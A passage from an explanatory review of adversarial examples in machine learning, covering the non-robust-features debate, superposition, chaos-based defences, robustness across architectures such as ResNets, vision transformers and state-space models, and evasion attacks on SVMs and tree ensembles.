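Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either collection. The new networks had learnt to recognise real cats from perturbations that people can't see. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new networks would have learnt nothing that works on unaltered images.

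Gabriel Goh pointed out that in the random version, a perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network can learn from that feature because the visible content no longer predicts the label. The next-class version avoids this problem because the visible content consistently predicts the wrong answer. A network that learnt from the visible dog would put every test dog in the next class and score near zero on the true labels. Ilyas and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network's answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. Perturbations made against a robust network had the opposite effect, with answers matching the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted ones 65.5%.

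Ilyas and colleagues trained the five architectures on the same next-class images, which were made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on real test images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This comparison has only five data points, but the theory predicts such a relation if accuracy and transfer both depend on how readily an architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features.

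Eric Wallace objected that the new network may just be copying the old one through its labels (distillation). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that copying across architectures can only mean copying features, and that copying features with no real predictive value wouldn't make a network accurate on new photographs. The logic seems right to me, though on this account the first network determined which features were passed on.

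### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are mere faults in a model, although the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper suggests that none are. He suspected that PGD adds real features of the target class to a picture because it follows the gradient towards that class. When it changes a picture of a dog so that the model classifies it as a plane, for instance, it may make the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky.

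To avoid this, he trained ten more ResNet18s and searched for perturbations that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one. He tested these perturbations on networks outside that group and repeated the next-class experiment with them.

| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Trained on the attacks: accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
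|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nearly every image therefore has a weak direction specific to one network, as we would expect if the weakness were arbitrary. A network trained on these perturbations learns nothing useful from them and relies on the visible content instead.

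Nakkiran also built a problem whose data have no vulnerable direction. Each image is all black or all white, with every pixel set to −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But Nakkiran gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of them until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, right or wrong. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image.

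After one pass through the data, the same network was still robust. Nakkiran argues that it first learns the correct boundary and later has to become very steep to fit the wrong labels, because the mislabelled images closely resemble correctly labelled ones. As in Storm and colleagues' circle, fitting the labels requires steep slopes, but here the slopes result from mistakes in the training set and can be prevented by stopping training earlier or correcting the labels.

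### What the exchange settled

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They argued that repairing faults such as overfitting therefore won't remove the problem. They also took the non-transferring examples as support, because a new network learns nothing from perturbations that don't transfer, and this result fits the trend line from the five architectures.

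That is a fair reading of Nakkiran's table, but the reply is weaker where it argues that networks trained on next-class images learn more from the perturbations than from the visible content. This was true in the original experiment and, narrowly, in Nakkiran's repetition with L2 attacks. With L-infinity attacks, the networks learned more from the visible content (40.4%) than from the perturbations (23.7%). The perturbations still carried useful information, since 23.7% is far above the 2.5% from non-transferring ones.

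Nakkiran also considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature you can invent a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs elsewhere. Goh constructed a related example by adding a useless, fragile term to a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows Goh's example. They argue that the next-class experiment rules it out, because an attack would flip only the useless term and the new network would learn the wrong labels from the robust part.

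*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 philosophical paper, says the sceptics failed to refute the empirical argument and largely extended it. The paper is right about the main finding, that ordinary attacks exploit patterns with real predictive value. But the black and white squares show that a network can be just as fragile without such patterns. Neither side measured how much of a typical classifier's vulnerability comes from each source, and removing the shared patterns might leave the weaknesses specific to each network in place.

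### Features that share directions inside a network

Useful patterns explain why different networks have the same weaknesses, but not how a network comes to confuse one pattern with another. In a more recent account, the confusion comes from the way networks store features as directions in the space of a layer's values. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than d features, which researchers call superposition, some must overlap.

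Suppose feature i has direction v_i, of length 1, and activation a_i. Reading feature j from the layer gives

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many slightly so that their effects add up. If 400 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "dog" by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2. The list of 400 changes has an L2 length of only 1. This is the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

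Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. They used a linear network whose hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, which forced the network to compress the classes.

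PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But in a linear network that direction is the gradient, which PGD follows anyway. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. There is stronger evidence in the result that 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. With the hidden layer's size fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose.

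Their most relevant result concerns transfer. They trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data:

- When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When inputs from pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred.
- When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

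In these small networks, the same kind of weakness can be unique to one network or shared across networks, depending on how tightly the data constrain what each network learns. This could reconcile Nakkiran's results with those of Ilyas and colleagues, although nobody has shown that it does in an ordinary image classifier.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the output. They compared the overlaps between class directions with the effect of each attack on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, so overlap is a poor predictor of these effects when the layer has a dimension for each class. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*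 reports that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed, so more overlap changed the form of the attacks without making the networks much more vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. These networks don't classify anything, so they count as vulnerable if an attack worsens the reconstruction. As Gorton and Lewis made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when features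 were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

In a real classifier, ResNet18, they could not change the amount of superposition. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a few features at a time, and found that these worked better on adversarially trained versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the inference is uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that such methods can find meaningful features even without superposition.

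Gorton and Lewis also suggest that interference compounds from layer to layer, which would bring the account closer to chaos. Their counts don't show steady growth. PGD raised the number of active features by between 12% and 39% at the first four places they measured, then by 179% at the last. A one-step attack raised the number at the last place by less than 2%.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and he scaled the attack to the size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the largest allowed perturbation was at least five times the size of an active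 weak feature, so keeping the weak features would have helped the network little.

### Can chaos protect a classifier?

Chaos could make a target easier to attack, but it could also hinder the attacker, who has to predict how the target will respond. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this argument to people. Parts of the brain behave chaotically, typically on timescales of less than a second, which may make a person's exact response to an image unpredictable. If so, an adversarial image seems less likely to work on people.

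AI Impacts offers no experiments to support the argument, and its page is marked as under review. Later studies test the question directly on human observers. The argument also has a gap, because an attacker only needs to make one answer more likely than another and can do so without predicting the exact response, just as someone can load a die without being able to predict a single throw. AI Impacts acknowledges that some behaviour of a chaotic brain may have predictable statistics.

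Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, built a defence for image classifiers that uses chaos deliberately. Before classification, they run the image X through 1,500 small random steps:

X_{k+1} = X_k − (τ²/2)∇U(X_k) + τZ_k.

U is a separately trained network that gives low values to realistic images, τ is the step size and Z_k is fresh random noise. Each step makes the image slightly more realistic and then adds the noise. An ordinary classifier scores the images from 150 such runs, and the defence averages the scores.

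This process can repeat the same rule indefinitely, unlike a classifier's layers, so it has a true Lyapunov exponent. Hill and colleagues measured the exponent at different noise strengths and found that it was zero when the noise was weak and became positive as the noise grew. The defence operates just past that transition, so its dynamics are only mildly chaotic.

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the undefended classifier had 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. With the defence, clean accuracy was 84.1%. Robust accuracy was 78.9% against an attack that ignored the random steps and 54.9% against an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over 15 processed copies of each image. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD.

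Hill and colleagues offer two explanations for the defence's robustness. One is that the random steps gradually erase the details of the starting image, including the perturbation, while the image's class survives much longer. The other is that the steps are chaotic and magnify every small change the attacker makes, so the gradients are little help in choosing the next one. Erasing the perturbation would be real protection, but the effect they attribute to chaos is gradient masking. The defence gave almost no robustness at 100 steps or fewer, and its robustness levelled off at around 2,000. These results fit both explanations, because both need long runs.

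There are good reasons to treat the robust accuracy of 54.9% as an upper limit. The adaptive attack relies on gradients, and such attacks can miss the weaknesses of erratic models such as k-winners-take-all. Hill and colleagues also designed their own evaluation, as did the inventors of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later weakened. Earlier defences that tried to clean images before classification had robust accuracies of only 15%, 9% and 0.5% under the strongest attacks that Hill and colleagues list.

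Even if the figure holds, the defence works only because the chaos is limited. The details of the image become unpredictable, but its class has to stay the same through all 1,500 steps. With stronger noise, the process produces noisy images instead of realistic ones, and if it ran for long enough, the image would change class and the classifier's answer would change too.

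## Which neural network architectures are vulnerable?

Most of the image classifiers in the experiments so far were convolutional networks, many of them ResNets, but other architectures are vulnerable too. Every standard architecture that researchers have attacked with a strong method loses nearly all its accuracy at the usual perturbation sizes unless it was adversarially trained. Among adversarially trained networks, robustness varies with the architecture, but usually less than it varies with the training recipe.

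### How each family processes an image

- A fully connected network links every value in one layer to every value in the next, with no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Nothing stops it from relying on faint, scattered pixel patterns, which an attacker can reverse.
- A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and builds larger patterns out of edges and textures. Filters that respond to fine texture may also respond to fine noise.
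- A residual network, usually convolutional, adds each block's input to its output. This may be why small changes grew slowly in Kent's ResNets.
- A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention, in which each patch takes a weighted average of information from all the others. Averaging may dilute local noise, but the weights depend on the image, so an attacker can change them too.
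- A hybrid combines convolution with attention, for example by running convolutional layers before a transformer. It may inherit the sensitivity of either part.
- A state-space model reads the image as a sequence of pixels or patches and updates a hidden state at each step. A small change may fade or accumulate along the sequence.

Several of these arguments could go either way, so only attacks on real models can settle them.

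### Ordinary training leaves every family exposed

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked publicly available ImageNet classifiers that had no adversarial training. The table gives some of their results for AutoAttack with L-infinity budgets, on pixel values from 0 to 1. MLP-Mixer is the closest to a fully connected network because it applies fully connected layers alternately within patches and across them. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network. Swin restricts attention to small windows, and Shao and colleagues count it as a hybrid.

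| Network | Family | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer-B | Fully connected | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional, residual | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18 | Residual | 70.0% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
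| ViT-L | Transformer | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B on ResNet features | Hybrid | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | Hybrid | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The transformers are clearly the most robust at the smallest perturbation size, ε = 0.001, but that is only about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. At three times that size, they do worse than VGG16 does at 0.001, so tripling ε more than cancels their advantage. At 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, all the networks do too badly for a useful comparison.

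State-space models fare no better. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, tested VMamba, which scans an image's patches along four paths, and MambaVision, which adds attention. The large versions seemed fairly robust to the one-step fast gradient sign method with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. VMamba kept 51% accuracy and MambaVision 53%, compared with 51% for ConvNeXt, 55% for Swin and 24% for ViT. But under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget, the accuracy of nearly every model dropped almost to zero.

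The one-step test also ranked ViT last, whereas Shao and colleagues had ranked it first. One-step attacks work well when the loss is nearly linear, so a low score may only mean that a model's loss is less curved. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) concludes that VMamba resists attack better than transformers do. Given the PGD results, any such advantage probably applies only to weak attacks or small perturbation budgets.

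### The dispute over transformers

Shao and colleagues thought that attention itself made transformers more robust, because transformers rely less on fine detail. To test this, they split PGD's perturbations into coarse and fine components and added each to the images separately. At a budget of 0.01, the fine component cut a ResNet50 variant to 3.3% accuracy and ViT-B to 33.4%, while the coarse component left them at 59.0% and 55.8%. Giving ViT-B features from a ResNet instead of raw patches raised its clean accuracy but made it easier to attack.

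This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks learn faint patterns that predict the label. It doesn't show that attention stops a network from learning them, because the models also differed in their training. The three plain ViTs were pretrained on 14 million images before training on the standard ImageNet set, and most of the convolutional networks had no such pretraining.

Shao and colleagues gave good evidence that the extra pretraining data does not explain the difference. Two convolutional networks with even larger pretraining sets kept only 8.1% and 6.5% at a budget of 0.001, while DeiT-S, a small transformer trained without the extra images, kept 43.1%. The rest of the training recipe is harder to rule out as an explanation. A ViT-B trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss, kept 59.8%, 20 points more than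 the ordinary ViT-B. This improvement is almost as large as the gap between the ordinary ViT-B and VGG16.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained them differently. They compared a DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 of similar size, training each for 100 passes through ImageNet. On clean images, accuracy was 76.8% for the transformer and 76.9% for the ResNet. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for the transformer and 17.8% for the ResNet. With a budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

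DeiT-S kept 43.1% in one study and about half that in the other. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the test images differed and Shao and colleagues' version had also been trained to imitate a convolutional network. Still, the gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet50 variant shrank from about 30 points to 4.

Bai and colleagues then gave both networks adversarial training, using a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. At first DeiT-S reached 35.5% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. When they replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, a smooth alternative that transformers normally use, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%.

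This study only partly matched the training recipes, though people often describe it as having matched them. ResNet-50 failed to train with the transformer's optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and became unstable with the transformer's strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). When DeiT-S used ResNet-50's recipe, its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell by 8.4 points. The final comparison therefore used different recipes. It shows that a convolutional network can be as robust as a transformer of the same size, which refutes the claim that transformers are inherently more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

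In an attack with textured patches covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, both without adversarial training. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images. After training with CutMix and one other kind of augmentation, ResNet-50 kept 52.4%, so the whole difference here came from the training images.

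### A larger comparison under adversarial training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, studied ViT and ConvNeXt in more detail. They also tried a convolutional stem, which uses a few convolutional layers in place of the step that cuts an image into patches. The results below are for small models on ImageNet, under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

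| Network | Family | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Residual | 66.8% | 26.4% | Bai and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Residual | 67.4% | 35.5% | Bai and colleagues |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 66.5% | 35.5% | Bai and colleagues |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 69.2% | 44.0% | Singh and colleagues |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | Hybrid | 72.6% | 48.1% | Singh and colleagues |
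| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, residual | 72.4% | 48.6% | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | Convolutional, residual | 72.7% | 49.5% | Singh and colleagues |

Different training methods account for much of the difference between the two studies. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T had 37.1% robust accuracy when trained from random initial weights with light augmentation and 50 passes through the data. Starting from an ordinarily trained network raised this to 41.6%, adding heavy augmentation raised it to 46.5%, and extending training to 300 passes raised it to 48.6%. These changes added 11.5 points without altering the architecture, whereas the best small ConvNeXt and the best small ViT, trained in the same way, are only 1.4 points apart. Robust accuracy also differs between two research groups' versions of Swin-B, at 48.1% and 56.2%.

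The convolutional stem raised ViT-S's robust accuracy by 4.1 points, although Shao and colleagues had found that a convolutional front end made a transformer less robust. Their front end was a full ResNet, but the difference in training probably matters more. Convolution helps a network pick up fine local patterns. Adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile ones, so convolution can then help the network find patterns that survive an attack.

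The ranking also depends on the norm. The large ConvNeXt with a stem beat the large ViT with a stem 56.1% to 54.7% against L-infinity attacks, the kind both were trained on. Against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, which neither was trained on, the ViT won 56.3% to 49.1%. Singh and colleagues conclude there is "no clear winner".

### Depth, width and activation functions

Kent found that deeper networks amplify attacks more, and he acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work. He says Huang and co-authors found in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) that deeper models were more robust than wider ones. But he argues that such studies examined only advanced convolutional designs, whose other components may have affected the results.

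Theory gives a reason to suspect that larger networks are more vulnerable. Kent cites another 2022 paper, by a different Huang and co-authors, in which the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rises with both depth and width. But a trained network's output may change far less sharply with its input than this bound allows. Kent found that width made little difference to his susceptibility ratio.

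He also cites Wu and co-authors' *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), which closely links robust accuracy to a model's stability under perturbation. A wider model could be more accurate on unaltered images but less stable, so its robust accuracy could be higher or lower.

Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts allow a fairly direct comparison of model sizes. ConvNeXt-S has twice as many blocks as ConvNeXt-T but the same number of channels, and ConvNeXt-B has a third more channels than ConvNeXt-S but the same number of blocks. All three had 50 passes of adversarial training with heavy augmentation.

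| Network | Blocks | Channels in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 18 | 96 | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 36 | 96 | 74.1% | 52.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 36 | 128 | 75.6% | 54.3% |

Doubling the depth raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points and added 22 million parameters. Widening the network raised accuracy by only another 2.0 points but added 38 million. There is only one model of each size, and each started from a different ordinarily trained network, but the result agrees with Huang and co-authors and contradicts any general rule that depth makes a network vulnerable. Width also helped in Singh and colleagues' survey of earlier models, where a ResNet-50 had 33.2% robust accuracy and a version from the same source with twice as many channels inside each block had 38.1%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026)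 is a residual network that is both very deep (94 layers) and very wide.

These results are compatible with Kent's measurements, because he studied only ordinary training, which doesn't directly penalise steep slopes. Adversarial training does, and a larger network can more easily fit the training images without becoming steep near them. Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need more capacity supports this explanation.

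Even among ordinarily trained networks, the link between depth and vulnerability is weak. In Shao and colleagues' tests at a perturbation budget of 0.001, ResNet18 kept 14.3% accuracy under attack, and the ResNet50 variant, with nearly three times as many layers, kept 13.2%. Their ViTs with 8, 12 and 24 layers kept 48.1%, 39.8% and 46.6%.

Replacing the ReLU activation function with GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 9.1 points and its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to GELU's smoothness, since its slope changes gradually while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses gradients to find its perturbations, and this jump can make the gradient at one image a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

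Some of this gain may be specific to their one-step training. The ResNet-50 that kept 33.2% in Singh and colleagues' survey was trained against a three-step attack, and ResNet-50s normally use ReLU. Training against stronger attacks may therefore recover much of the robustness lost by using ReLU, although the two training recipes could differ in other ways.

Larger images don't necessarily make a network easier to attack either. As in the linear example, extra inputs can help the classifier as well as the attacker. Singh and colleagues trained a large ConvNeXt on images of 224 × 224 pixels and tested it on larger versions. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3% for 256 × 256 images and was still 56.6% for 320 × 320 images, which have twice as many pixels as the training images. At 8/255, it fell from 30.4% to 27.9% for the largest images.

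### State-space models as dynamical systems

State-space models are a better test of the chaos hypothesis than the other families, because they repeat an update rule within each layer. For an input sequence u₁, u₂ and so on, the basic rule is

x_k = A x_{k−1} + B u_k, y_k = C x_k,

where x_k is the hidden state at step k, y_k is the output, and A, B and C are matrices that the model learns. Changing one input by δ changes the hidden state m steps later by AᵐBδ. If A multiplies a difference by 0.99 at each step, only about 0.00004 of it remains after 1,000 steps, and the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.99, or about −0.01. Such a layer is the opposite of chaotic. In Mamba, a newer state-space model, B, C and the step size depend on the input, so a perturbation can alter the rule as well as the state.

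In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that a model's output error stays within a bound when its update rule is fixed, as in S4 and DSS, but may explode when the rule depends on the input. They then trained small four-layer models, including Mega, which adds attention, feeding in each CIFAR-10 image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels.

The table gives results for an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the model's predictions for an image and for its attacked version.

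| Model | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary: AutoAttack | PGD training: clean | PGD training: 10-step PGD | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8% | 1.0% | 64.7% | 36.2% | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 76.0% | 0.6% | 64.9% | 37.3% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| Mamba | 72.6% | 0.4% | 58.7% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Mega | 79.1% | 0.8% | 72.5% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 37.5% |

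S4 and DSS have bounded errors, but after ordinary training they still lose almost all their accuracy under attack. Like linear classifiers, they can be vulnerable even when small input differences don't explode. The risk of exploding errors also doesn't predict which model is least robust. Mamba, which has that risk, kept slightly more accuracy than S4 and DSS after PGD training and slightly less after TRADES.

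Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best balance of accuracy and robustness. Their figures support this for models trained with TRADES. But after PGD training, Mega had the highest accuracy of the four under 10-step PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

Qi and colleagues also trained S4 with PGD on MNIST, using a budget of 0.3. The model classified 53.3% of unaltered digits correctly but 99.9% of digits attacked with 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so the PGD figure overstates the model's robustness. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.3%. Qi and colleagues think the model had overfitted to PGD's perturbations.

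These models are too small and too inaccurate to represent the whole family. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned larger pretrained networks with TRADES and found that the ranking changed with the dataset. The state-space model did best on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but ViT did better than it on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks with 100-step PGD, not AutoAttack, so gradient masking could still affect these figures.

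### Which differences survive

Perturbations transfer better between models of the same family, so comparisons that reuse perturbations made for another model need particular care. In Malik and colleagues' one-step tests, perturbations made for the smallest ViT reduced accuracy to 50% on the next larger ViT but only to 88% on a VMamba of similar size. A researcher who attacked VMamba only with perturbations made for transformers would greatly overestimate its robustness.

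Certified accuracy avoids the problem of weak attacks, but differences in ordinary accuracy can still distort comparisons between networks. Shao and colleagues used a method that denoises many noisy copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. At an L2 radius of 0.5, it certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S and 26.8% for ResNet50. But ViT-S was already more accurate on the denoised images, at 64.8% against 47.8%. As a share of the images each network classified correctly after denoising, the certified images were about 61% for ViT-S and 56% for ResNet50, so most of the gap comes from the difference in accuracy on denoised images.

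Recent work doesn't single out one family of architectures as robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench as of February 2025, including the convolutional ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one study in which ordinarily trained transformers weren't necessarily more robust to attack than convolutional networks, and another in which transformers trained with a special penalty were.

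The best-supported differences between architectures are modest and depend on the training. Without adversarial training, transformers tolerate tiny perturbations better than many convolutional networks, but much of that lead disappears when the models are matched in size and training time. After adversarial training against L-infinity attacks, ConvNeXt is slightly more robust than ViT to those attacks, while ViT has a larger lead against L2 attacks. Adversarially trained models also benefit from smooth activation functions and greater capacity, including greater depth. No choice among these architectures replaces adversarial training. Even Bai and colleagues' ReLU ResNet-50, the weakest of the adversarially trained ImageNet models, kept 26.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, while every ordinarily trained network in Shao and colleagues' table fell to zero at a smaller budget.

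## Do other learning methods, other tasks and human vision show the same weakness?

Every architecture compared so far was a neural network trained by gradient descent. Attackers can also fool older learning methods, which work quite differently. Some of these have no layers and no usable gradients, so they are a good test of the idea that adversarial examples come from differences growing inside a network.

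### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) compares an input with stored training examples and adds up the similarities. Its score for an input x is

g(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b,

where x_i is a stored example, y_i is its label (−1 or +1), α_i is its weight, b is a constant and k is a measure of similarity called the kernel. With the simplest kernel, the score is linear. The popular RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), falls towards zero as x moves away from the stored example, at a speed set by γ. Both kernels have derivatives, so an attacker can follow the gradient of an SVM's score much as with a neural network.

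Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, evaded programs that detect malicious PDF files. The programs represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal might corrupt the file. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, a linear SVM almost always missed a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. SVMs with the RBF kernel were harder to evade. Attackers who didn't know the trained model, but practised on a copy trained with 100 files, did almost as well as those who knew everything about the detector.

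A neural network with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either SVM. But its score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the attack stalled after a few steps, an early case of gradient masking. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate files, the attack kept moving and succeeded far more often.

### Decision trees and boosted ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each checking whether one input value exceeds a threshold, and gives its answer at the end of the path, called a leaf. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of earlier trees.

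A decision tree's score stays constant until an input feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. The Jacobian is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, as the logarithm of zero, is minus infinity. By that measure a tree is perfectly stable. But its Lipschitz constant is infinite, because an arbitrarily small change in input can make the score jump. Neither number measures how far an image is from the nearest threshold where its predicted class changes.

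An attacker can work that out without gradients. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a problem for a standard optimisation program:

1. Give every threshold question a variable that is 0 or 1, and require the answers to be consistent. A pixel below 0.3 must also be below 0.5.
2. Require each tree to end in exactly one leaf, the one its answers lead to.
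3. Require the leaf values to add up to a score on the other side of the boundary.
4. Among all the answers that satisfy these rules, find the set that needs the smallest change to the image.

This gives the true minimum, which an attack may not find. The problem is NP-hard, so the running time can become impractical for large ensembles.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and a random forest (an ensemble of trees trained separately) were as accurate as the neural network and the RBF-SVM, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, but were the easiest to fool under all four measures of distance between the original and altered images. The RBF-SVM appeared to be the hardest to fool.

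This ranking compares the trees unfairly with the neural network and the RBF-SVM. An exact method found the smallest change that would fool the trees, while the other two faced only a gradient attack, which may have missed smaller changes. But the linear models also faced an exact attack, and the trees still took smaller changes to fool. This is evidence against explaining all adversarial examples by linearity, since tree ensembles are highly nonlinear.

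Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, attacked larger ensembles with a faster search that uses only the model's predictions. The search picks a direction, finds the distance to the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, then tries slightly different directions to see whether the distance shrinks. The table gives the average L-infinity change needed to fool boosted trees, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The hardened ensembles come from a training method described below.

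| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Change found by search | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.072 | – |
| MNIST | Hardened | 98.0% | 0.373 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.3% | 0.049 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hardened | 90.3% | 0.156 | – |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | Ordinary | 99.8% | 0.168 | 0.064 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | Hardened | 99.7% | 0.406 | 0.315 |
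| RNA data (cod-rna) | Ordinary | 96.5% | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| RNA data (cod-rna) | Hardened | 88.0% | 0.062 | 0.054 |

The search overestimated the ordinary ensemble's robustness by a factor of 2.6 on 2s and 6s, so the figures of 0.072 and 0.049 are probably too high as well.

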